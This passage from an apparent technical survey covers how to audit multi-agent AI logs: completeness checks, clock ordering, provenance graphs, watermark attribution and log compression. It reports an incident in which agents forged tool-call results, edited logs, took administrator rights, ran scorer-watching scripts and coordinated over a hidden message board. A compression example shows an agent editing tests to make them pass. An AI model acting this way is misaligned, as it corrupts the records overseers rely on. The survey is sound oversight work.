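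Other agents set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had submitted their tasks and shut down. In a transcript, this appears as one call that starts a script and returns. The span for that call closes when the call returns, so it also misses whatever the script does later. Wijk and colleagues classified 3,146 entries on the board as automated logs but expect that they missed many more, since agents kept inventing new formats. Linking such an entry to an agent requires a record of running processes or a traceable name in the message.

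### Altered records and independent copies

A record can also be false, as with the altered tool-call results in about 7% of Wijk and colleagues' transcripts. The two main remedies each protect against a different kind of alteration.

Logs can be kept in append-only storage outside the agent's reach. The recording software immediately sends each entry to a separate system that the agent's environment has no credentials for. The Hugging Face case supports this design. Agents often edited the log files they could find in their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism.

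Append-only storage does not help with a result that was already false when it arrived. To find such a result, an auditor needs a second record, such as the tool server's own log or a list of the processes that ran. The auditor looks for each call in both records and investigates any call that differs or appears in only one. The second record must come from beyond the point where the result could be altered, and the agent must not be able to change both records, so a second copy of the same transcript would not work.

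The message board was a partly independent record, since it held the messages themselves and the transcripts held the calls that wrote them. But agents may have been able to alter the board too. By July 19, they had gained administrator rights on the system that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. The investigators found agents trying to edit or delete messages but no successful attempt, though they couldn't check July 19 because they had no transcripts from that day. They consider it unlikely that agents materially altered the copy, partly because agents had little reason to delete messages. This seems reasonable, but an operator who wants a reliable second record should copy the board continuously, not a week after the events.

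### Testing how much is missing

An auditor with two records can also estimate how complete one is by sampling entries from the other and checking whether the first contains them. On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues randomly chose 100 messages posted to the board between July 7 and 13, leaving out file fragments. For each message, an analysis agent searched the roughly 1,300 transcripts for the tool call that had written it. The agent had instructions to try other methods if the search failed.

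| Result of the search | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased the call | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the call, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

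The rows add up to 101, perhaps because the message from the background script fits two of them. In the text of their report, the investigators count 93 messages with a known call and six more with a likely agent, which leaves one unexplained.

With a sample of 100, chance alone could move these results by several percentage points. The 95% interval for the 93 messages runs from about 86% to 97%. The investigators' summary that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board fits this interval well. For the 99 messages with at least a likely agent, the interval runs from about 95% to nearly 100%. The investigators write that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, which is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone can establish.

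The completeness test estimates only the share of messages whose origin the transcripts contain, which can differ from the share of agents or tool calls they contain. An agent that posted 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that posted one. An agent that read the board and acted on what it found, but never posted, could not appear at all.

Testing the dataset with messages from the board was also bound to give a good result, because OpenAI had chosen most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address. Both the selection and the test would have missed agents that communicated only in other ways. Other channels included other parts of Artifactory, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory, and the investigators' searches suggest that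 little relevant communication happened elsewhere. However, their search for other channels missed one, in which agents wrote messages into the property fields of stored items. A search for deleted messages found it instead.

The same kind of test gave a very different result on the earlier set of about 285 transcripts. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the 15, so part of the apparent gap came from the search. The later test has the same limitation, because it counts any call that the analysis agent overlooked as missing.

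In its larger repeat of the test, OpenAI sampled 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to a transcript. Allowing for some missed matches raises the estimate to roughly 30%. This is not strictly comparable with the 93%, which covers all kinds of message, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap that large.

### Identifying authors without a log

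Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text, for example because someone pasted a report by several agents into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for working out which agent wrote which part. The method watermarks each agent's text by hiding a statistical signal in it as the agent writes.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. Each agent has a secret key that produces a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases, which the method applies to the scores before the pick. A second value, which depends on the agent and the preceding few tokens, determines which tokens get which part of the pattern. The favoured tokens therefore keep changing, and a reader should not notice any preference.

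An auditor needs a registry that lists each agent's key. For the token at position j, the auditor calculates x_j(a), the value that agent a's pattern gives to the token that actually appears there. One token is weak evidence, so the auditor takes the average over a window of w tokens that starts at position t:

f(t, a) = [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)] ÷ w

If agent A wrote the passage, f should be higher for A than for the other agents. The method then takes the margin between the best-matching agent and the runner-up. Where the text changes from one agent's to another's, the window contains some of both, and the margin tends to shrink. The method adds up the margin's deviations from its average and places a boundary where the running total is furthest from zero, if that distance passes a set threshold. It then assigns each segment to the agent with the strongest signal.

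Nian and colleagues tested this method on conversations among four to six agents, organised in three ways. It assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that received only the text, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, were weak competitors and never got more than a third right. A much older statistical method, which compares passages with examples of each agent's writing, reached 73 to 77% without any hidden signal, and two existing watermarks reached 74 to 84%. In each setting, the new method beat the better watermark by about two to seven percentage points. It did much better at recovering which agent's text followed which.

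The researchers also removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent had caused the failure. Accuracy was at most about 4% without the signal and 22 to 24% with it, which still means blaming the wrong agent more than three times out of four. When the names were present, accuracy was 33 to 54%. Adding the signal did not measurably reduce accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, but the test used only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

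The method has to be in place before the agents write the text, and their software has to support it. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal, and Nian and colleagues do not consider agents that try to suppress or forge it. The method also identifies only who wrote a text. If agent B wrote a paragraph saying it had run the tests, the method can attribute the paragraph to B, but an auditor needs another record to find out whether B ran them. Short tool calls would be harder to attribute than reports because they contain fewer tokens to average over.

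### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires some operators to keep logs, but it does not explicitly require a record of every tool call. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be technically able to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, throughout the system's lifetime. A tool call that rejects a job applicant would probably count as such an event, while a call that lists the contents of a folder might not. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Under a delay that the EU adopted in 2026, these logging duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU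 safety laws cover. Many coding agents are unlikely to count as high-risk, so their operators would still decide what to record.

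## Ordering and linking calls across agents

Even a complete set of transcripts does not show how calls in different transcripts relate to each other, so the auditor in the planner example could not tell which version of data.csv agent B had read.

### Why clock times are not enough

Comparing timestamps can give the wrong order for calls made on different machines, because the machines' clocks may disagree. If A and B ran on different machines and the log puts A's write (a3) at 14:02:07.31 and B's read (b2) at 14:02:07.36, the read could still have come first if the clocks disagreed by more than 0.05 seconds.

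Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gives the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock as at most one part in a million. Two such clocks can drift apart by two microseconds every second, or about 0.17 seconds a day. Machines can correct their clocks by sending each other the time, but each message takes a slightly unpredictable time to arrive. For clocks that follow his correction rule, Lamport proves that the largest difference between any two is approximately

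ε = d(2κτ + ξ)

Here d is the largest number of steps a message needs to travel between any two machines, κ is the drift rate, τ is the longest gap between messages on any connection, and ξ is the unpredictable part of a message's delay. Suppose messages need at most two steps, each connection carries one every 60 seconds, and the delay varies by up to 5 milliseconds. The clocks then agree to within about 10 milliseconds. Almost all of that difference comes from the variation in delay, so sending the time more often would barely help.

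Lamport also shows that, for timestamps never to contradict cause and effect, clocks must differ by no more than about the shortest time in which one machine can affect another. Well-synchronised clocks easily meet this condition when agents react to each other through their models, because a model usually takes at least a second to respond. Such clocks are therefore good enough to order most conversations between agents. They help less with a3 and b2, because neither agent was waiting for the other, so the two calls could have been only a few milliseconds apart.

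A tool call also takes time. If a3 started before b2 and ended after it, B may have read the old contents, the new contents or a mixture. Lamport leaves open what counts as an event, so an auditor can treat the start and end of a call, both of which a span records, as two events.

One good solution is to use a log from the machine that stores the file. That machine handles both calls, so the order of its entries is enough to establish the order of the calls, regardless of the agents' clocks. Requests can arrive in a different order than the agents sent them, but the order in which the machine carried them out determines which version B read.

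Entries on the message board in the Hugging Face case had timestamps. Wijk and colleagues list two agents that posted their public keys there 1.2 seconds apart on July 13. Both posts went to the same store, so their order is probably reliable. The timestamps do not show when other agents read the keys.

### Happened-before

Lamport defined an order that needs no clocks. He treats a system as a set of processes, each with its own sequence of events, that send each other messages. Event x happened before event y if at least one of these conditions holds:

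- x and y are in the same process, and x comes first.
- x is the sending of a message, and y is the receipt of that message.
- x happened before some event z, and z happened before y.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happened before the other. Concurrent events could be hours apart. The happened-before relation is a partial order, which means that it orders some pairs of events but not others. If x happened before y, that only means x could have influenced y. An agent's first call happened before its hundredth, but may have had nothing to do with it.

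In the planner example, each agent is a process, and starting a subagent counts as sending it a message. This links the transcripts in two places, so p1 happened before a1, and p2 happened before b1. A file can also carry a message. If B wrote the only report in the folder at b3, and P read it at p3, then b3 happened before p3. No chain of links leads between a3 and b2 in either direction, so on this evidence they are concurrent.

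Software can track the relation with counters, which Lamport calls logical clocks. Each process adds one to its counter for every event and sends the current number with every message. A process that receives a message moves its counter past the message's number. If event x happened before event y, x therefore has the lower number.

An event with a smaller number did not necessarily happen before one with a larger number, since concurrent events can also have different numbers. Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently developed vector clocks in the late 1980s to fix this. Each process keeps a list of counters, one for every process, and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver compares the incoming list with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, then adds one to its own counter. Event x happened before event y exactly when no number in x's list is larger than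 the matching number in y's, and at least one is smaller.

The table gives both clocks for the example, with each list in the order P, A, B.

| Agent | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner P | p1: 1, (1,0,0) | p2: 2, (2,0,0) | p3: 6, (3,0,3) | p4: 7, (4,0,3) |
| Agent A | a1: 2, (1,1,0) | a2: 3, (1,2,0) | a3: 4, (1,3,0) | a4: 5, (1,4,0) |
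| Agent B | b1: 3, (2,0,1) | b2: 4, (2,0,2) | b3: 5, (2,0,3) | b4: 6, (2,0,4) |

Calls a3 and b2 both have the number 4. Lamport breaks such ties by ranking the processes arbitrarily, which gives a complete order. The write comes first if A ranks above B; otherwise the read does. Either order fits the log, and an auditor who saw only one could easily mistake it for the order in which the calls happened. Lamport points out that the events determine only the partial order. Auditors therefore have good reason to distrust a timeline of a multi-agent log if its maker has not explained how they placed calls that the log leaves unordered.

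The vector clock for a3 is (1,3,0) and the one for b2 is (2,0,2). The number for P is smaller in a3's clock, but the number for A is larger, so the calls are concurrent and the clocks don't establish which came first.

A vector clock holds one counter per agent, so with 1,200 agents and four bytes per counter, each message would have to carry 4,800 bytes of counters. An auditor can avoid this overhead by working out the counters afterwards from transcripts that record which messages each agent sent and received. Only the links between transcripts have to be recorded while the agents are running.

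### The example solved

With only the order of calls within each transcript, the number of possible overall orders is

12! ÷ (4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650

There are 12! ways to arrange twelve calls, and for each agent only one of the 4! arrangements of its own calls is right.

The three links between transcripts reduce the number of possible orders to 990. They fix the order of most of P's and B's calls: p1, p2, b1, b2, b3. Then come p3 and p4, with b4 before, between or after them, which gives three possible orders. A's four calls can fall anywhere after p1, among the seven P and B calls that follow it. There are 330 ways to choose four of those eleven places for A's calls, and 3 × 330 = 990.

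A's write comes first in 195 of these orders and B's read comes first in 795. These counts don't give the probability of either outcome, because some orders are more likely than others, depending on how long each call takes. If B's folder listing took a minute and A's calls took a second each, A's write almost certainly came before B's read.

The count also shows that P may have submitted its work before A replaced data.csv, which happens in 164 of the 990 orders. No link runs from any of A's calls back to P, so nothing in the log shows that P waited for A to finish.

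Suppose the record of b2 includes a content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and this hash matches that of the file a3 wrote. If nothing else had written the same contents, the match adds a link from a3 to b2 and leaves 195 orders. These orders differ in other ways, such as whether A ran its tests before B wrote its report, but B read A's version in all of them. If the hash had instead matched the old file, and nobody had restored the old contents, 795 orders would remain, and in all of them B would have read the file before A wrote its version.

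So the number of orders that remain possible is a poor measure of how well an auditor understands a log. An audit needs the links that bear on its question, and a total order would be harder to get and mostly irrelevant. None of the span fields in the earlier table holds a content hash, although a hash takes little space and can be recorded without storing the file.

### Messages outside the log

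The happened-before relation depends on knowing about every message. Lamport gives the example of a person who makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The friend's request can get the lower timestamp, because the telephone call is not part of the system. No method that uses only events inside the system can guarantee the right order.

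Agents can also communicate through channels that the log does not cover, as some did through an outside service in the Hugging Face case. "Concurrent" therefore means only that the records contain no path between two calls. One reliable link is enough to show that agent A could have influenced agent B. To show that they acted independently, an auditor needs both the absence of any recorded path and evidence that the records cover every channel the agents could have used. Investigators should therefore be much more cautious about concluding that agents did not coordinate than that they did.

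### Estimating missing times

The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them with a method they put together quickly on their second visit and substantially revised on their third.

The investigators started from places where a tool result showed the agent the real time, such as the output of the `date` command or a web response with a fresh date. An analysis agent wrote a program to find these places. Transcripts contain many strings that merely look like dates, so the program checked that each one came from a relevant tool call. It also rejected times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. Near the start of a transcript, the investigators sometimes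 also used the time of the agent's first post on the message board.

Between two known times, they assumed that every entry took equally long. If entries i and j have known times T(i) and T(j), the estimate for an entry k between them is

T(k) = T(i) + [T(j) − T(i)] × (k − i) ÷ (j − i)

For example, suppose an agent saw the time 02:00:00 at entry 100 and 02:10:00 at entry 140. Entry 110 is a quarter of the way along, so its estimated time is 02:02:30. This estimate is accurate if the agent kept a steady pace. But if entry 105 was a command that ran for eight minutes, the other 39 steps took about three seconds each, and entry 110 happened at about 02:08:28, six minutes later than estimated.

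The investigators could not interpolate times for calls before the first known time in a transcript or after the last. For these calls, they extended the line if at least four nearby known times fitted it well, and otherwise used the approximate start or end time. They also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the method.

They tested the method about 139,000 times by removing one known time, estimating it from the known times around it, and comparing the estimate with the removed time.

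| Result | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Median | about 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | about one minute |
| 99.8% of tests | within five minutes |
| Fifth-largest error | about 20 minutes |
| Largest error | about nine hours |

These figures probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Wijk and colleagues could test a known time only if there were other known times reasonably close by on both sides. An agent that ran a script printing the time every few seconds contributed many easy tests, while an agent that never saw a clock contributed none. The test also includes few times from the start or end of a transcript, where the method is weakest. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that some estimates there may be off by hours. They add that testing every known time, including those without close neighbours, would have been better.

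The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 tool calls. For the ten calls whose results contained the time, their figures were right to within a few seconds. For the other ten, which lay between such calls, their estimates were right to within a few minutes. This check is more independent because the true times came from OpenAI's records. But ten interpolated calls are too few to reveal rare large errors, and the sample again left out the ends of transcripts.

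The method is precise enough to order events that are hours apart. Wijk and colleagues used it to trace how agents learned to fake tool calls. On the afternoon of July 9, an agent called GSTX announced that it had added forged text to the start of a tool result. Around 2:00 on July 11, another agent found out how to suppress the real result as well. Around 8:30 that morning, an agent called DAVJUL7 replaced the process that handled tool calls. An error of five minutes would not change this order.

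Questions that depend on differences of a few minutes are harder to answer. On the evening of July 9, an agent warned others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had all gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, compared with at most four in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This suggests that the experiment had crashed them, although the investigators did not have a chance to confirm it. A few timing errors of two or three minutes could lower or raise the count of seven.

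Estimated times can also put discoveries in the wrong order. At least three other agents seem to have faked tool calls shortly before GSTX did. The investigators suggest that the timestamps may be inaccurate, or that nobody may have noticed these agents because they didn't publish easy-to-use code. One search dated a faked call to before the message board existed, which the investigators think is a mistake, perhaps because the estimated time was far off.

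Links between agents could reveal some of these errors. An agent that copied GSTX's code from the board must have done so after GSTX posted it. If the estimated times put the copy before the post, at least one of them is wrong. Checking every matched pair of posts and reads this way would also test the estimates for parts of transcripts where agents rarely saw a clock.

### Provenance graphs

Even exact times cannot always show whether one agent influenced another. DAVJUL7 published its method on the board as a file in 21 parts. Within 30 minutes of that, an agent called KAM1196A developed a different way to swap one command for another. Wijk and colleagues describe the two efforts as parallel, but KAM1196A could have read DAVJUL7's messages first. To settle this, an auditor needs to know what each agent read and what it did with it.

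A provenance graph records this kind of link, usually in the vocabulary of W3C PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Its three types of node are entities (pieces of data), activities (things that happen) and agents (whoever or whatever is responsible). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this vocabulary to AI agents.

| PROV node | What PROV-AGENT represents with it | In the planner example |
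| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | prompts, responses, data that tasks use or produce | each version of data.csv, the report |
| Activity | tool executions, calls to a model, ordinary computing tasks | a3, b2, b3 |
| Agent | AI agents, people, organisations | P, A, B |

The edges represent relations between the nodes. A tool execution *used* its inputs, and an output *was generated by* the execution that produced it. A response *was attributed to* an agent. If a tool relied on a model's answer, the tool execution *was informed by* that model call. In PROV, these edges point backwards in time, from a result to what it came from.

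A backward query follows the edges from a result to its sources. Suppose an auditor of the planner example has found a wrong figure in the report that P submitted. With a graph that includes file versions, the query runs as follows:

1. Start at the report and follow "was generated by" to b3, the call in which B wrote it.
2. Follow the link from b3 to b2, because B wrote the report from what it had read.
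3. Follow "used" from b2 to the version of data.csv that B read.
4. Follow "was generated by" from that version to a3, and from there to agent A.

If B had read the old version, step 4 would lead to whoever created the file before P began. This works only if the two versions of data.csv are separate nodes. If they shared a single node for the file name, the query would reach both writers and would not show whose figure B had copied.

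Souza and colleagues extended Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, to record agents' tool and model calls. A developer adds one line above a tool's code, and Flowcept records the inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. Flowcept links these records as the agents run, so nobody has to infer the links later.

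One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, and another program scores those settings. An AI agent using the language model GPT-4o then chooses one. Its choice also feeds into its decision about the next layer, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the print.

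If the agent makes a surprising choice at layer 2, an engineer can query backward from the decision to the tool execution that produced it, then to the GPT-4o call with its prompt and response. Another branch leads to the scores, the physics model and the sensor data, so the engineer can check whether the sensor data were wrong or the agent misjudged good data. A forward query from the same decision finds the later layers it could have affected.

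Souza and colleagues demonstrate these queries on a workflow that imitates the printing system, which was still under development. They do not measure how often the graph leads to the true cause, or how it performs with many agents. The method suits the printing tools unusually well because each is a function with defined inputs and outputs. It is less suited to a coding agent's shell commands, because a wrapper does not record which files they open.

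### Dependency explosion

The printer also shows that following every link can give a correct answer that doesn't narrow the search much. Each decision depends on the one before it, so the full history of a decision about layer 1,000 includes the previous 999. Going by the steps that Souza and colleagues describe, each layer adds at least eight nodes: the decision, the tool execution, the scores, the predicted result, the scoring run, the physics run, the sensor data and the sensor run. A query for that history would return about 8,000 nodes. A forward query from layer 1 would likewise return every later decision.

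In computer forensics, this problem is called dependency explosion. Investigators of a break-in often work from operating-system logs, which record each time a program reads or writes a file or opens a network connection. A web browser may run for days, load thousands of pages and save hundreds of files. The log does not show which page led to which file, so to be safe an investigator has to link each saved file to everything the browser had loaded before it. For a program that alternates between reads and writes, with 1,000 of each, this gives 500,500 links. If another program then reads one of those files, everything it writes afterward must also be linked to everything that file was linked to.

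A language model's context window has the same effect. When B writes its report in b3, the model's input contains P's instructions, the folder listing from b1 and the contents of data.csv from b2. Any of these could have shaped the report, so a graph meant to include every possible source has to link the report to all of them. After 500 calls, each new call has up to 500 earlier results as possible sources. On a shared message board with about 63,000 messages and 1,200 agents, there are about 76 million possible pairs of a message and a reader.

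Forensic researchers have tried several remedies, and most of them have some counterpart for agents.

One approach is to divide a long-running program into smaller units of work, such as a browser tab or a single request to a server. The investigator then links an output only to inputs in the same unit. This sharply reduces the number of links but misses any influence that passes between units unless the software records it. Subagents are natural units of this kind. Since A has its own context window, its calls can depend only on P's instructions and on what A has read. An auditor can therefore exclude everything else that P read, unless P passed it on or A found it in a shared file.

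A more exact remedy is taint tracking, in which software marks a piece of data and follows the mark through every operation in the program. This slows programs considerably. It also works poorly for language models, because every part of the input is used to calculate the output, so the mark would spread to everything. The nearest equivalent is to remove one input, run the model again and see whether its action changes. Because models vary between runs, an auditor would have to repeat this many times for each input. Wijk and colleagues could not have done this for most of the agents, because OpenAI had shut down the research model.

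Other methods keep all the links but rank them, so that investigators look at unusual or influential ones before routine ones. Wijk and colleagues did something similar for messages, counting a read only if the agent had done something non-trivial in response. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored each read from 1 to 5 for how much it had changed what the reader did next. For some charts, the researchers squared these scores, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1. In a ranking of all the board's messages by how many agents reacted and how strongly, GSTX's code for faking tool results came 43rd.

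Ranking makes a huge graph usable, but it can hide the link an auditor needs. A message that tells an agent to carry on might get a low score because the agent's behaviour did not change, even if the agent would have stopped without the message. The scores are also a language model's judgments about what caused what, and the investigators do not report testing them against known cases.

### Recorded and inferred links

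A provenance graph can contain both recorded and inferred links, which look the same in the graph but rest on very different evidence. Software records some links as they happen, using identifiers such as the one that joins a result to its call or the trace identifier that a planner passes to its subagent. Other links are inferred later from similar text, close timing or an agent's reasoning.

| Link | Basis | How it could be wrong |
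| --- | --- | --- |
| P started A | recorded parent span | the span is correct, but A later took instructions from elsewhere |
| B read the version that A wrote | matching content hashes | another writer produced identical contents |
| One agent read another's message | matching text or identifiers in two transcripts | two messages have similar wording |
| One agent's technique came from another's | similar methods, a few minutes apart | both agents found it independently |

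Errors in inferred links compound along a chain. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of four links is right only about 66% of the time. Wijk and colleagues, for example, traced assignments through several agents to the chief coordinator, and every step relied on a language model having read the transcripts correctly. These assignments are convincing evidence that the coordinator had wide influence, but weaker evidence that it was responsible for a particular agent's action.

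Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that a uniform structure does not guarantee that records mean the same thing. In one system, a parent link might mean that one agent started another, while in a different system it might mean that one agent gave another a task. An auditor who combines logs from both systems could therefore hold an agent responsible for work it never requested.

A simple precaution is to store with each link how it was established and which log entries support it. The auditor can then run a query twice, once with every link and once with only the recorded ones. If an agent appears responsible in both results, the finding does not depend on guesses about influence. If it appears responsible only when the query includes inferred links, the auditor can check by hand the inferred links behind that result, which are usually far fewer than those in the whole graph.

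## Compressing logs without losing the answer

A log is no shorter after its calls have been put in order and linked. A single transcript in the Hugging Face case could hold several million tokens, so the investigators worked mostly from shortened versions. To save reading time, a compressed log has to be readable as it is, which nearly always means leaving something out. A zip archive doesn't save reading time because the reader has to unpack it to its original length.

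Whether an omission matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A view (a shortened or regrouped version of a log) can be useful for answering one kind of question but misleading for another.

### Removing repetition

Coding agents spend much of their time going round in cycles. Suppose an agent makes these seven calls:

read, edit, test, edit, test, edit, test

Run-length encoding replaces immediate repeats with one copy and a count, so "test, test, test" becomes "test × 3". It does nothing for this sequence, because no call directly follows another of the same kind. The repeating unit is a pair of calls, and finding such units takes grammar compression, which gives a frequent pair a name of its own and then looks for pairs again:

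1. Count the neighbouring pairs. "Edit, test" occurs three times, "test, edit" twice and "read, edit" once.
2. Define X as "edit, test" and substitute it. The sequence becomes read, X, X, X.
3. Apply run-length encoding, which now works. The result is read, X × 3.

If the agent had run the loop 300 times, the log would have 601 calls, but the compressed version would be no longer than this one.

Log entries are rarely identical because they contain file names, times and process numbers. So software first reduces each entry to a template, a fixed text with gaps where entries differ. "Tests finished in 3.2 seconds" and "Tests finished in 4.1 seconds" both fit the template "Tests finished in _ seconds". If the software also stores the values from the gaps, it can rebuild the original log exactly, but a reader who wants a short log will usually see only the templates.

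Suppose the values in the example were these:

| Cycle | File the agent edited | Test result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | parser.py | 2 of 10 tests fail |
| 2 | parser.py | 1 of 10 tests fails |
| 3 | test_parser.py | all tests pass |

In the last cycle, the agent changed the tests instead of the program. "Read, then edit and test three times" is accurate, but an auditor who saw only that line and a final pass would probably conclude that the agent had fixed the program. If the template treated "edit program" and "edit tests" as different calls, the compressed log would be "read, (edit program, test) × 2, edit tests, test". This is barely longer, and the repetition ends at the cycle an auditor would want to inspect. The information is lost because whoever writes the templates decides which differences to ignore.

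Folding can also remove the order of calls across agents. If three edits to a file are folded into "X × 3" with only one start time and one end time, an auditor can't tell whether another agent read the file before or after the second edit. Keeping each call's start and end times next to the folded entry avoids this and takes little space.

### A million entries, a few thousand files

The message board in the Hugging Face case was a much harder test of repetition removal. Of the 1,200,597 entries whose names began with "zz", Wijk and colleagues identified 1,048,169 as file fragments and grouped them into 5,855 files, an average of about 179 fragments per file.

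They worked with AI agents to write patterns that matched the ways agents had numbered their fragments, such as "17of240" followed by a long string of encoded text. They deliberately made the patterns too broad. Software then sorted each group by fragment number, joined and decoded the text, and checked whether the result was a valid file of a known type.

| Result | Groups or files | Board entries |
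| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoded into a valid file | 4,489 | 619,366 |
| Clearly a file, but incomplete or corrupted | 1,366 | 428,803 |
| Possibly a file, without clear evidence | 918 | 33,271 |
| Single entry that resembles a fragment | 13,088 | 13,088 |

The investigators counted only the groups in the top two rows as files. About 41% of the entries they grouped therefore belong to files that nobody could rebuild. These files have a higher compression ratio than the files that decoded (314 entries per file compared with 138), so a high ratio is a poor measure of how much information has survived.

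Even a decoded file may not be readable. Over three quarters of the decoded files were gzip archives, which someone still had to unpack. Another 28 were in a format that the encryption program OpenSSL produces, so decoding them showed only that an encrypted file existed.

The 179 to 1 ratio also covers only the fragments. Grouping them left 5,855 files and 152,428 other entries, so the whole board shrank by a factor of about 7.6. More than half of what remained, 81,751 entries, was uncategorised, and most of these looked like fragments that the patterns had missed. Looser patterns would have left fewer entries uncategorised, but the investigators decided against them because they might have put more entries in the wrong category. This was the right choice for an audit, because readers can see how many entries are uncategorised but can't see which labels are wrong.

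Grouping the fragments made it much easier to find out what the agents had shared, because a single fragment means nothing by itself. The investigators could also check for missing fragments when a name included the total number. In the vast majority of these cases, the total matched the number they had found. Some of the mismatches came from agents that seemed to have stopped partway through sharing a file.

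But a list of files can't be used to measure activity over time, and counting raw entries would make an agent that posted one file in 1,000 fragments look 1,000 times as busy as an agent that posted one message. The investigators kept every fragment in the data and labelled it with the number of fragments in its file. They could then count each fragment of a 1,000-fragment file as one thousandth of a file. If 750 fragments were posted before noon and 250 after, the morning would count for 0.75 of a file and the afternoon for 0.25. Because this method removes no entries, an auditor can still check any of them.

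Pattern searches fail when the answer is not in the text. Agents had left scripts behind to watch the scorer, and the investigators searched for typical names to find these scripts' reports. They found 351 entries but expect most to be false positives, because an agent could accidentally set off its own script and produce the same message as the scorer would.

### Views compiled from one parsed log

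A transcript mixes reasoning, requests, commands and results, and folding repeated calls does little for a reader who wants to follow all of these. Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, point out that tool results usually take up most of a transcript's tokens, while the important decisions are scattered among them. Their tool, VCC, borrows its design from compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form that a computer can run. It takes a transcript from Claude Code and processes it in four steps:

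1. Lexing splits the raw file into records and discards the kinds that contain no conversation.
2. Parsing gives each remaining record a type, such as user message, reasoning, tool call or tool result.
3. Line assignment numbers every line of the parsed transcript, once.
4. Lowering produces three views from the same numbered lines.

VCC makes three views of a log. The full view prints every line. The UI view approximates what the user saw and shortens each tool call to one line. The adaptive view shows only the blocks that match a search, with each block's type. VCC numbers the lines before it makes the views, so a line number in any view refers to the same place in the full view.

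In one of Zhang and Agrawala's examples, a user with a dog and a cat asks for a program to keep track of them. The agent first checks whether the program already exists, and the UI view reduces this check to one line:

`* Read "src/pets.py" (.txt:18-20, 23-25)`

Lines 18 to 20 of the full view hold the call, and lines 23 to 25 hold its result, which is an error because the file did not exist. The one-line version does not show the error. An auditor who used the UI view to list the files the agent had read would wrongly include this one, but following the pointer would correct the mistake in seconds.

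VCC's adaptive view labels each search match by the part of the transcript it came from, which an ordinary text search doesn't do. In the same transcript, a search for "dog" finds the word in the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the code the agent wrote. In an audit, the labels help distinguish a password that reached the agent in a tool result from one that the agent used in a tool call.

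The full view, which Zhang and Agrawala describe as lossless, preserves everything in the parsed transcript but not everything in the raw file, because VCC removes some records before it numbers the lines. These removals make sense for studying how an agent approached a task, but several of them could change the answer to an audit question.

| What VCC removes before the full view | Question it could affect |
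| --- | --- |
| API errors and progress records | Did a request fail before it succeeded? |
| File history snapshots | Which version of a file existed at the time? |
| Calls to internal tools, such as the to-do list | Which tools did the agent call? |
| Text that the harness inserted, such as system reminders | Which instructions did the agent have? |

VCC's pointers lead only to the full view, so they can't help an auditor find a record that the view omits. Giving each line the identifier of its raw record and printing a count of the discarded records would fix most of this.

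To test whether a log's format matters, Zhang and Agrawala used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks through the interfaces of simulated apps. One model attempted 90 training tasks twice. After each attempt, a second model, the reflector, read the log and added advice to a memory file. The reflector read raw logs in one condition and used VCC's UI view and full view in the other. The researchers then froze the file and gave the first model two sets of new tasks.

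| Model doing the tasks, and reflector | Reflector's tokens, raw log and VCC | Reduction | Pass rate on 168 tasks, raw log and VCC | Pass rate on 416 tasks, raw log and VCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 22.1 million, 7.6 million | 66% | 92.9%, 94.0% | 84.7%, 86.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 20.5 million, 8.8 million | 57% | 90.5%, 92.9% | 71.0%, 74.3% |
| Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.3 million, 12.6 million | 46% | 71.4%, 75.6% | 53.5%, 54.7% |

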